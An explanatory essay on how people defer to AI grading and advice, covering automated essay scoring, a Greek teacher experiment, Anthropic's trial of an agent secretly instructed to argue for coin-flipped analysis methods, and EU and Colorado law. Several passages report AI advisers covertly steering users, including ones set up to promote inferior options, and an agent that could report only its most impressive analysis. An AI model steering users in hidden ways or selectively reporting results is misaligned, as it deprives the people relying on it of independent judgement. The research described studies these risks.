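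The procedure also saves labour. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. In September 2026 the Tribune reported that people were still reviewing at least a quarter of the scores.

### When the machine checks the grader

The GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, has used a program called e-rater to check human essay scores. ETS, which runs the test, introduced this check in 2008, according to the test-preparation company PowerScore. One person and e-rater each scored an essay from 0 to 6. If their scores differed by less than half a point, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person scored the essay, and the student received the average of the two human scores. For example, if the first person gave a 5 and both e-rater and the second person gave a 4, the student would receive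 4.5.

That rule may no longer apply. *Interpreting Your GRE® Scores*, ETS's leaflet for 2026–27, states only that the evaluation of each essay includes a score from e-rater. It gives no threshold for a second reading and does not explain whether e-rater's score counts towards the result.

Under the older rule, e-rater's score never changed an essay's score directly, but it determined whether a second person had to grade the essay. If the first grader agreed with e-rater, that grader's score stood. Otherwise, a colleague shared the decision. The company would therefore have to pay for 300 extra readings if a grader disagreed with e-rater on 300 essays in 1,000, but only 100 if a grader disagreed on 100. That gives an employer a reason to question the first grader, even if that grader is the better judge of writing. There is no evidence that ETS penalised graders for this. *Examining the Calibration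 Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test* describes another way ETS checked graders, which was to have them score sets of essays chosen to show whether they applied the standard accurately.

A grader who can't see the machine's score may still learn to predict it. In Texas, graders would have to predict another person's score instead, and the safest way to avoid an expert reading is to give a score near the middle. A 2 for ideas triggers an expert reading only if the other grader gives 0, while a 3 triggers one if the other grader gives 0 or 1.

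The same problem could affect universities that use AI as a second marker. This use is reasonable because human marking is inconsistent. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites evidence that racial and gender bias, and earlier impressions of a student, influence teachers' marks. A large difference between a teacher's grade and the AI's could prompt the teacher to recheck the grade.

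But the AI's grades may differ from people's most often on the essays where a good marker is most useful. Three leading AI systems, tested on more than 750 undergraduate essays, matched the degree class that people had awarded only about half the time. They often misjudged the best and worst work, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026). A Chinese news report on the study (张, 2026, in *AI与人*) adds that the AI scored essays that people had given 75 a few marks lower on average, and essays given 50 somewhat higher. The researchers still saw a role for AI as a "second pair of eyes" that flags large differences for a person to review.

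Suppose a university reviews every grade that differs from the AI's by more than eight marks. If a teacher gives an excellent essay 78 and the AI gives it 68, the teacher has to defend the grade. Giving the essay 76 would avoid the review. A teacher who uses the whole range of marks will face more reviews than one who gives everybody about 60, whether or not the marks are right.

### Greek teachers and the harsh AI grade

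In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece would correct a suggested grade that was plainly wrong. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that the grade came from a colleague, and the rest that it came from an AI system.

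The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which were correct, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The suggested grade of 5 was thus three points too low in the harsh version and three points too high in the lenient one. Teachers then entered their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade in either direction.

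| Suggested grade of 5 | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points from fair | 1.58 points from fair |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points from fair | 1.81 points from fair |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. They report this as 22%, which is the difference divided by the average distance under the human label. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

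The AI label made no significant difference to the lenient grade. The confidence interval was wide (−0.63 to 0.41), so the lenient version alone could not rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. However, in a model combining the two versions, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

Teachers' own grades were further from the fair one in the lenient version than in the harsh version, whichever label they saw, so the results don't show that teachers saw through the lenient grades. The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is also overstated, because the label mattered only when the suggestion was harsh, and teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague. When asked afterwards how willing they were to let AI grade, they averaged −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. Some evidently left a harsh AI grade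 in place even though they weren't enthusiastic about AI grading.

Why they did so is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent, and attribute most of the effect to teachers' views of its ability. But in their study, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even in the harsh version, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may partly have been justifying their choice.

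The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap. Still, there is no sign that familiarity with technology made teachers better at catching the AI's mistakes.

### How much weight the suggestion carried

The experiment measured the effect of the label, not of anchoring, because every teacher saw a suggested grade.

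Suppose a teacher would give an essay 60 on their own, but awards 66 after seeing the software's suggested grade of 70. The suggestion's weight in the final grade is (66 − 60) / (70 − 60), or 60%.

A teacher who sees the suggested 70 first never records the 60 they would have given alone. Researchers can instead compare randomly assigned groups of teachers who grade with and without the suggestion. If the groups average 66 and 60 on the same essay, the average weight given to the suggestion is again 60%. Every teacher could have moved six marks, or six in ten could have copied the 70 while the rest ignored it. The difference matters to a university because the teachers who copied may not have read the essay.

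Whether 60% is too much depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose the teacher's marks are typically off by 6 points and the software's by 5, their errors are independent, and neither tends to mark too high or too low. The best weight for the software is then 6² / (6² + 5²), or about 59%, so the teacher's 60% is almost exactly right. If the software is typically off by 12 points instead, its best weight is 6² / (6² + 12²) = 20%, and the teacher should have awarded 62.

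The same calculation gives a rough estimate of anchoring in Greece. If teachers would have given the fair grade of 8 without a suggestion, the harsh 5 carried a weight of about 46% when it came from a colleague (1.38 / 3) and 53% when it came from an AI (1.58 / 3). Most of the effect would then come from seeing any grade at all, and the AI label would add little. These weights may be too high, since some teachers might have given less than 8 anyway, for instance if they thought the wrong answer was the most important one.

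No other known experiment from 2025 or 2026 measures how far graders move towards an AI's grade. The closest comparison is with the pathologists who gave an AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. A registered experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, was designed to test how context and explanations affect teachers' use of suggested grades. It was due to finish in January 2026 but has no known results.

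### Why the next experiment might find something different

Goulas and colleagues measured only how much the AI label added to the effect of a suggested grade. An experiment that compares an AI's suggestion with no suggestion would measure the full effect of the suggestion, so it could easily find an effect much larger than 0.30 points without contradicting the Greek result. Graders could anchor strongly on a suggested grade even if the AI label made no difference.

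The direction of the AI's errors also matters, and it varies between systems and tasks. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), all seven models tested gave lower marks on average than teaching assistants had given the same student projects. The average gap ranged from 6 marks out of 100 for Haiku 4.5 to 48 for GPT-6 Sol. In a test on 50 bioscience essays, described in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, ChatGPT's average marks were usually higher than people's, but it gave the stronger essays lower marks than people did.

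If an AI pulls grades towards the middle, its suggestions will be too harsh for strong students and too lenient for weak ones. The suggestions in the Greek experiment happen to fit this pattern, because work worth 8 and work worth 2 both got a suggested grade of 5. Its results imply that strong students would lose marks and weak students would gain them, and that labelling the suggestions as coming from an AI would somewhat increase the strong students' losses.

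The Greek teachers also had an unusually easy task, because they had the list of correct answers. A teacher marking an essay has no such list and is less sure of their own grade. That teacher has good reason to give a suggested grade more weight, but is also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

Time probably matters as well. Each Greek teacher judged one suggested grade in a survey that typically took seven minutes. A teacher with 100 essays may read the first few closely and then skim the rest to see whether the suggested grades look plausible. But reading every essay properly would use up much of the time the software was meant to save. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that universities and colleges in a British trial have met this problem, and that AI marking may not save academics any time in the long run.

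### What an appeal does to the teacher's choice

The Greek teachers knew that no student would complain. In a real school, students may appeal a grade that seems too low but have no reason to appeal one that is too high. If they can see the AI's grade, they can cite it when appealing a lower grade from the teacher.

Suppose a teacher thinks an essay deserves 60, the AI suggests 70, and answering an appeal takes an hour. If 20% of students would appeal after seeing their grade lowered to 60, but only 2% would appeal against a 70, then giving a 60 adds 12 minutes of work on average and giving a 70 adds about one. If the AI suggests 50 instead, raising the grade to 60 makes an appeal less likely, so the teacher saves time by overriding the AI. The right to appeal therefore encourages teachers to correct harsh suggestions and accept generous ones. It could offset the extra deference to harsh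 AI grades found in Greece, but it would also inflate some marks.

This depends on what students can see and what the person hearing the appeal asks for. If students never learn the AI's grade, a teacher who lowers it gives them no new argument. If the reviewer treats the AI's grade as an independent second opinion, a teacher who followed it can use it to defend even a harsh mark. But if the teacher has to justify the mark with passages from the essay, copying the AI's grade becomes risky, because a teacher who hasn't read the essay closely will struggle to do that.

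In Texas, a parent or school district can ask to have a person rescore an answer. The request carries a fee, which the state waives if the score changes, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). No teacher has to defend the original score, so the appeal does not influence whoever gave it. However, the fee may discourage families who are unsure of winning.

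The Dallas school district requested thousands of rescores, and about a third of the scores went up, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A Texas judge was not persuaded that this counted against the scoring engine, writing that a rescore can show that a person and the engine disagreed but not necessarily which was right.

The judge has a point, because human scorers also disagree with each other about written answers. The district may also have chosen the scores that looked most doubtful, so a third may overstate how often scores would rise in general. A fairer test would be to have new scorers mark a random sample of answers, some first scored by the engine and some by a person, without knowing which were which. Equal rates of increase would reflect the ordinary uncertainty of marking, but if the engine's scores rose much more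 often, the district would have good evidence that the engine was harsher than human scorers.

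## Expert analysts working with an AI agent

The Greek teachers could work out the fair grade by counting correct answers. Experts also have to make choices on which competent colleagues would disagree, and these have no correct answer to check against. Researchers therefore can't measure deference on such choices by planting errors in the advice.

Researchers can assign the advice at random. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent whose opinions depended on a coin flip. An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, here by writing and running code, and can also give advice along the way. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the agent, published the trial in October 2026.

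### The farm cooperative

The analysts specialised in causal inference, using data to estimate what effect a policy had. Their client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. About 40% of the farms had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. It set a productivity gain of about 3–4% as the standard but did not say how to measure productivity.

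Farms had chosen whether to enrol, so the analysts had to allow for the possibility that better-run farms were more likely to sign up. They made four choices to reach an estimate. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the options, and a Chinese news report on the trial, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

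| Choice | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time (difference-in-differences), or levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

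An expert could defend either option in each pair. For example, yield per hectare shows whether the land produces more, while yield per unit of cost shows whether farmers get more for their money.

The analysts used Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the choice came up and make the strongest honest case for it. The agent was not to lie, invent data or conceal unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly contradicted that view. A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured extending or discontinuing the service.

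This design doesn't need a comparison group that gets no advice. Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare on their own and all of them ignore the agent. Analysts whose agent favours yield per hectare will match the agent 80% of the time, and those whose agent favours the alternative will match it 20% of the time. The average across the two groups is 50%, whatever the analysts' own preferences are.

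### What 86% agreement means here

Across the four choices, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent argued for it than when it argued for the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip that set which option the agent argued for also determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, analysts would have chosen the same option whatever the agent said. The agent happened to argue for that option about half the time, which accounts for the other 14 points of the 86%.

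In 38 cases, analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its view. 凤凰网 reports that they changed their minds in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 percentage points. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before consulting the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in one short line.

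KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result, so the delay is a reason for caution about the trial's borderline findings, but it could hardly have produced an effect of 72 points.

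The analysts faced no penalty for disagreeing with the agent. They had no supervisor to answer to, no form to fill in and no patient or defendant who might be harmed. The trial therefore shows that deference can be very strong without institutional risk, but it can't show how the same analysts would behave at work. They might check more carefully if they had to defend the method to colleagues, or defer more if they had other reports due that day.

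### Experience did not reliably help

Analysts who had more experience, had more education or trusted AI less were not reliably less influenced, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report. With a sample of 50, these comparisons could miss a moderate difference. Most of the analysts rated themselves proficient or expert, but almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and all the analysts were new to farming.

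In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), expertise did seem to matter. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, but they finished less of the test.

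The kind of question may explain the difference. An invalid solution contains an error that an expert can find. Weighting farms equally is a respectable method, so an expert who examines that recommendation may see no reason to look further.

### How the steps settle the conclusion

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it opposed one. The estimated effect was 17 points and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted. That effect was 23 points and was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.110). With only about 25 analysts in each randomly assigned group, the trial could easily have missed real effects of this size.

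By the time analysts reached the recommendation, though, their earlier choices had largely determined it. Each of the four choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's standard was only 3–4%. Suppose the estimate starts at 3.5% and each choice moves it up or down by one point. An analyst who always follows the agent will get 5.5% if it favours the option that raises the estimate in three of the four choices, and 1.5% if it favours the option that lowers the estimate in three of them. The first estimate is above the board's standard and the second is below it, so the agent doesn't need to argue for a recommendation.

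The results fit this account. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service using only the options the agent had favoured on the four choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory and fitted a formula to few recommendations, so the 82% may partly reflect luck and is less certain than the 72-point effect.

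People who use agents often believe they keep the important decisions for themselves. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, they consistently said they kept high-level thinking and matters of "taste" and delegated work that was easy to check. A later Anthropic analysis of coding sessions describes a similar division, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. That division is less reassuring in data analysis, because the method can change the answer. The cooperative's board decided what it wanted to know, but the answer depended on how somebody measured it.

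The trial's coin flips didn't depend on the data, but an agent in normal use generally looks at the data before deciding which analysis to report, which gives it another way to influence the conclusion. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of statistical selection. Four choices with two options each allow 16 analyses. If the advisory service had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Analyses of the same farms are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower, but an agent that reported the most impressive result would still mislead the board more than 5% of the time. Researchers can study how an agent selects an analysis by running it again with the same instructions, which they can't do with a person.

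### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, a questionnaire asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They couldn't look back at their conversation with the agent. Most correctly remembered which options they had chosen. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

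Analysts who followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as those who departed from it at least once. Their confidence averaged 71 and 73, respectively, on a scale where 0 meant the recommendation was little better than a coin flip and 100 meant they would stake their professional reputation on it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's positions had been assigned.

These answers may be honest. The questionnaire asked why an option was better, and that doesn't depend on who thought of the argument for it. An analyst who had learned the same argument from a textbook would probably not have mentioned the textbook either. People also leave out influences that don't involve AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that the researchers had altered. The altered prices influenced the estate agents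 as much as they influenced students, but most of the estate agents, unlike the students, didn't admit it.

People may not notice an AI's influence even when its advice is bad for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary financial and emotional decisions. Two of the advisers were secretly set up to promote an inferior option, and they multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 87% of people still called the simpler of these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Anthropic's agent was honest and argued only for defensible options, so its users had even less reason to be suspicious.

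### Why a written reason proves less than it used to

Institutions often treat a written reason as evidence that someone thought about a decision. The British and Polish systems that required reasons for overrides relied on this assumption, and so does a manager who asks an analyst to justify a method. A written reason is useful evidence only if people who have thought about a choice write better reasons than people who haven't.

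Suppose half of a firm's analysts weigh both options before choosing and half just pick one. Without an agent, 90% of the careful analysts can write a convincing reason for their choice, but only 30% of the others can. A manager who reads a convincing reason can then be 75% sure that its writer weighed both options (0.45 out of 0.60). If every analyst has an agent that supplies good arguments, and 90% of both groups can write a convincing reason, the manager can be only 50% sure, the same as before reading it.

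A signature has the same weakness, as does a review that looks only for mistakes. Every choice in the trial was defensible, so a reviewer could approve all four without learning that a coin flip had settled most of them. The researchers could see the agent's influence because they knew what it had been told to favour and could compare the questionnaires with the conversation logs. An employer could also keep such logs, but reading them takes time and staff may object to the monitoring.

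The reviewer could ask the analyst for the best argument against the chosen option, or for the result that would have followed from it. An analyst who had heard only one side would find this harder to answer. But the agent could also write the answer for the analyst, so the question is a better test in a conversation than on a form.

### Persuaded, or just going along?

An analyst who followed the agent may have found its argument convincing, or may simply have seen no reason to object. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave this open, and their evidence fits both explanations. The analysts' confidence and their use of the agent's arguments suggest persuasion, but someone who went along without much thought and later had to explain the choice would probably give the agent's argument too, because it was the only one they had heard.

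Many analysts seem to have had no view for the agent to change. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick describes this as anchoring.

Two changes to the trial could help separate the explanations. For a random half of the choices, the agent could state its preference without arguing for it. If the effect stayed near 72 points, the arguments would have added little. The researchers could also give the analysts a similar dataset a week later, without the agent. Analysts who had been persuaded would tend to use the same methods again, while those who had just gone along with the agent would return to their usual ones.

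It matters whether an analyst is persuaded by the AI agent or just going along with it, because the remedies differ. A persuaded analyst has considered an argument and needs to hear the other side. An analyst who is going along may need more time, or a clearer sense that the choice is theirs.

### Was it a mistake to follow the agent?

An analyst who has no strong preference between two defensible methods loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion, and saves time they could spend checking the code. Most research on reliance defines overreliance as accepting a wrong answer, but that definition doesn't work when both methods are defensible.

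The analysts who worked with the agent also made serious errors far less often than 11 others who chose to do the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know which group each analysis came from found serious flaws in the methods or code of three of the 50 analyses done with the agent and six of the 11 done without it. That difference is unlikely to be luck. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But because the 11 chose not to use AI, they may have differed from the others in skill or in how up to date their methods were. The comparison therefore suggests that analysts would do worse without the agent, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much worse.

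The stronger argument against deference is that it can hide disagreement among many analysts. If 100 teams choose independently between two methods, readers can infer from their disagreement that the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the teams would split 60 to 40 on their own, but all use an agent that favors the more popular method and decides 72% of their choices. About 17 of the other 28 teams would choose that method anyway, so about 89 of the 100 would use it. Readers would see near-unanimity that came mostly from one piece of software. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, and Anthropic raised a similar concern in its report on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists.

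When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it positions, it still had consistent preferences, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. But it may not argue for those preferences as hard as an agent told to make the strongest case, so its influence in normal use could be well below 72%.

### Does supervising an agent wear people down?

The trial's analysts worked with the agent for about an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use makes people worse at supervising agents. An agent produces plans, code and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user spends more of the day approving its output. Constant approvals are tiring, and people who rarely do the underlying work lose the skill to recognise a bad proposal. The paper builds on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out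 that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they have to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. An agent that argues neatly for one option could then get more approvals than one that explains why the choice is difficult.

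Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and report no new experiment. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbots and from users' descriptions of their own work, so a long-term decline in skill among people who supervise agents is plausible but not yet established. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work is under way. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

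They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because explanations can act as anchors too. Anthropic's trial supports this view. The agent explained its preferences clearly and honestly, and its explanations reappeared in the analysts' answers.

### Remedies, and what anyone has tested

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They did not test either idea. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having users record their view first, but this did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial.

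In the 38 cases in which analysts spoke first, the agent's effect on them was 53 points, compared with 72 across all choices. As a rough estimate, asking analysts for their opinion first might therefore reduce the agent's influence but leave most of it in place. The reduction may be even smaller than this, because analysts who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than those who give one only when asked.

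Presenting the case for both options addresses the main weakness the trial revealed, which was that the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. This could still fail if the agent argues one side better, or if a busy analyst reads only the first argument. A trial could randomise the order of the arguments and the agent's preference, then measure how much of the 72 points remains.

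For choices like the cooperative's, an agent could also run all 16 analyses and report every estimate. Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain how the conclusions would change under the alternatives before putting his name to an analysis. The cooperative's board would learn that the estimated gain ranged from −0.5% to 7.5%, depending on the method. It could then decide whether it cared more about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. The board is better placed to decide this than the analyst or the agent, because the answer depends partly on what the cooperative wants. The approach becomes unwieldy with more choices, since ten would produce 1,024 analyses.

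Ai2 interviewed 17 researchers for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* and found that they wanted to inspect which methods an agent had used and to check its work against original sources. These safeguards don't fully address the problem in the trial, because the analysts already knew which methods they had used and needed a reason to consider others.

Employers could also measure deference among their own staff. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its user catches them, but this can't detect deference when no option is wrong. An employer could instead adapt Anthropic's method by randomly varying which of two acceptable options the agent suggests and counting how often the final report uses the suggested one. Staff would have to know about these checks, and knowing might make them more careful than usual.

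### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

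The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec said that an assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and that selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints could be forms of steering.

The agent in the trial met neither standard because the researchers had told it to favour one side, so the trial doesn't show how well models meet these standards without such an instruction. The standards are also easier to apply to a political argument than to a statistical method. Always weighting farms equally doesn't serve an agenda in any ordinary sense, and a model's output may not show that equal weighting was a choice.

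An agent also couldn't discuss every choice with the analyst. Even a simple analysis involves dozens, such as how to round figures or treat a missing value, and an analyst who had to consider each one would soon approve them all without reading. The agent would need a way to pick out the ones that deserve a person's attention. In the cooperative's case, it could rerun the analysis with each alternative and raise only the choices that move the estimate across the board's 3–4% standard.

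## Laws that ask whether an advisory score decided the case

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. The bank then decides whether to lend. After a bank refused a loan to an applicant known in court papers as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

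Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If SCHUFA was right that its score was only preparation for a bank employee's decision, neither organisation had made a solely automated decision. OQ then couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, or from the bank, which had never seen the formula.

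The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, perform or end a contract. The German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low. Scoring remains legal because the GDPR permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. But a scoring agency may now have to give an applicant an explanation even when the lender issued the refusal.

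The court set no percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is probably relying on it, but the refusals show only that the bank's decisions agree with the score. People with poor scores often have low incomes and existing debts, which a loan officer would notice without the score. Comparing applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off would provide better evidence, as comparing defendants near the boundary did in Albright's study of Kentucky. If the bank lends to 80% of applicants just above the cut-off and 15% of those just below it, and their incomes and debts are alike, the score is determining the outcome in most of these cases. If the two rates are close, the loan officers are probably weighing other things. The bank holds this evidence, so a credit agency may become the legal decision-maker because of the bank's habits, which the agency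 can't observe.

A second ruling, in case C-203/22 in February 2025, concerned what the applicant can learn. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose. The explanation might show the customer how different data would have changed the result, but not whether anyone at the phone company considered departing from that result.

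In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use an automated decision to enter into a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal did not redefine "solely", so it would leave the SCHUFA test in place. The EU's revised consumer-credit directive, which set 20 November 2026 as its starting date, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, whether or not a person also took part.

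### Colorado's presumption

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before the old law had taken effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. As passed by the Colorado General Assembly, it covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

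The law covers a tool if it "materially influences" one of these decisions. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the statutory definition, which requires the tool's output to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and to affect the outcome, including by ranking, scoring, recommending or "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision.

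An employer rarely knows what it would have decided without the tool, so the second part would be hard to prove. The department therefore wrote a presumption into the rules it adopted on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the adopted text. Colorado presumes material influence if the tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" or similar output about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision.

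The August and October drafts also included the condition that the outcome be consistent with the output. This makes little practical difference, because under the adopted rules an employer that went against the output can still use that fact to rebut the presumption.

The department had consulted on two definitions of a trivial factor. Under the first, an output was trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, an output was trivial if it was not a substantial factor, and it might not be one if independent information played a significantly larger role. An AI score that counted for 20% of a hiring decision, with interviews counting for the rest, would be more than trivial under the first definition but might be trivial under the second. Business groups preferred the second. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making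 Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the department's choice of that definition in the October draft.

### How an employer can rebut the presumption

In one example in Colorado's adopted rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. Colorado still presumes that the scores had a material influence, because the manager saw them during the decision. The manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review, but could not do so after hiring the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

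According to Staney, an employer can show that the person deciding:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had the expertise the subject required
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The first four items describe the conditions of the review, and the last describes its result. The stricter of the Colorado Department of Law's two August proposals also listed a judgement that the decision-maker had recorded before the output was available. Such a record would be more informative than proof that the manager had time to read, because it shows what they thought without the score. It would also let the employer calculate a switch rate. However, the heart-sound trial showed that people who record a judgement first do not necessarily resist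 bad advice.

If an employer can't rebut the presumption, it must send a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required this notice to describe the roles of the tool and any human reviewer. In one of the draft's examples, the employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that it gave an automated score and the interviewers' scores equal weight. An employer can describe a fixed formula like that accurately, but it will find a manager's informal use of a score harder to describe, since people often leave the AI out of their reasons, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did.

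The candidate can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Staney reports that the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" the reviewer. The ban on AI assistance should prevent a second automated recommendation from influencing the reviewer, but a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already rejected the candidate may still anchor on that decision.

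California's narrower rules start on the same date and apply only if a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a tool falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer would use much the same evidence in both states, but in Colorado it is covered by default and has to argue that it should be exempt.

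These duties may not be enforced immediately, because in early December the rules were adopted but not yet final, and enforcement was on hold. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, attributes the hold to a suit that the AI company xAI filed in April against the earlier law. Staney reports that the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. After that, only the attorney general will be able to enforce the law, with no new right to sue for rejected candidates, and employers will have 60 days to correct a violation.

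### Testing the presumption on biased hiring advice

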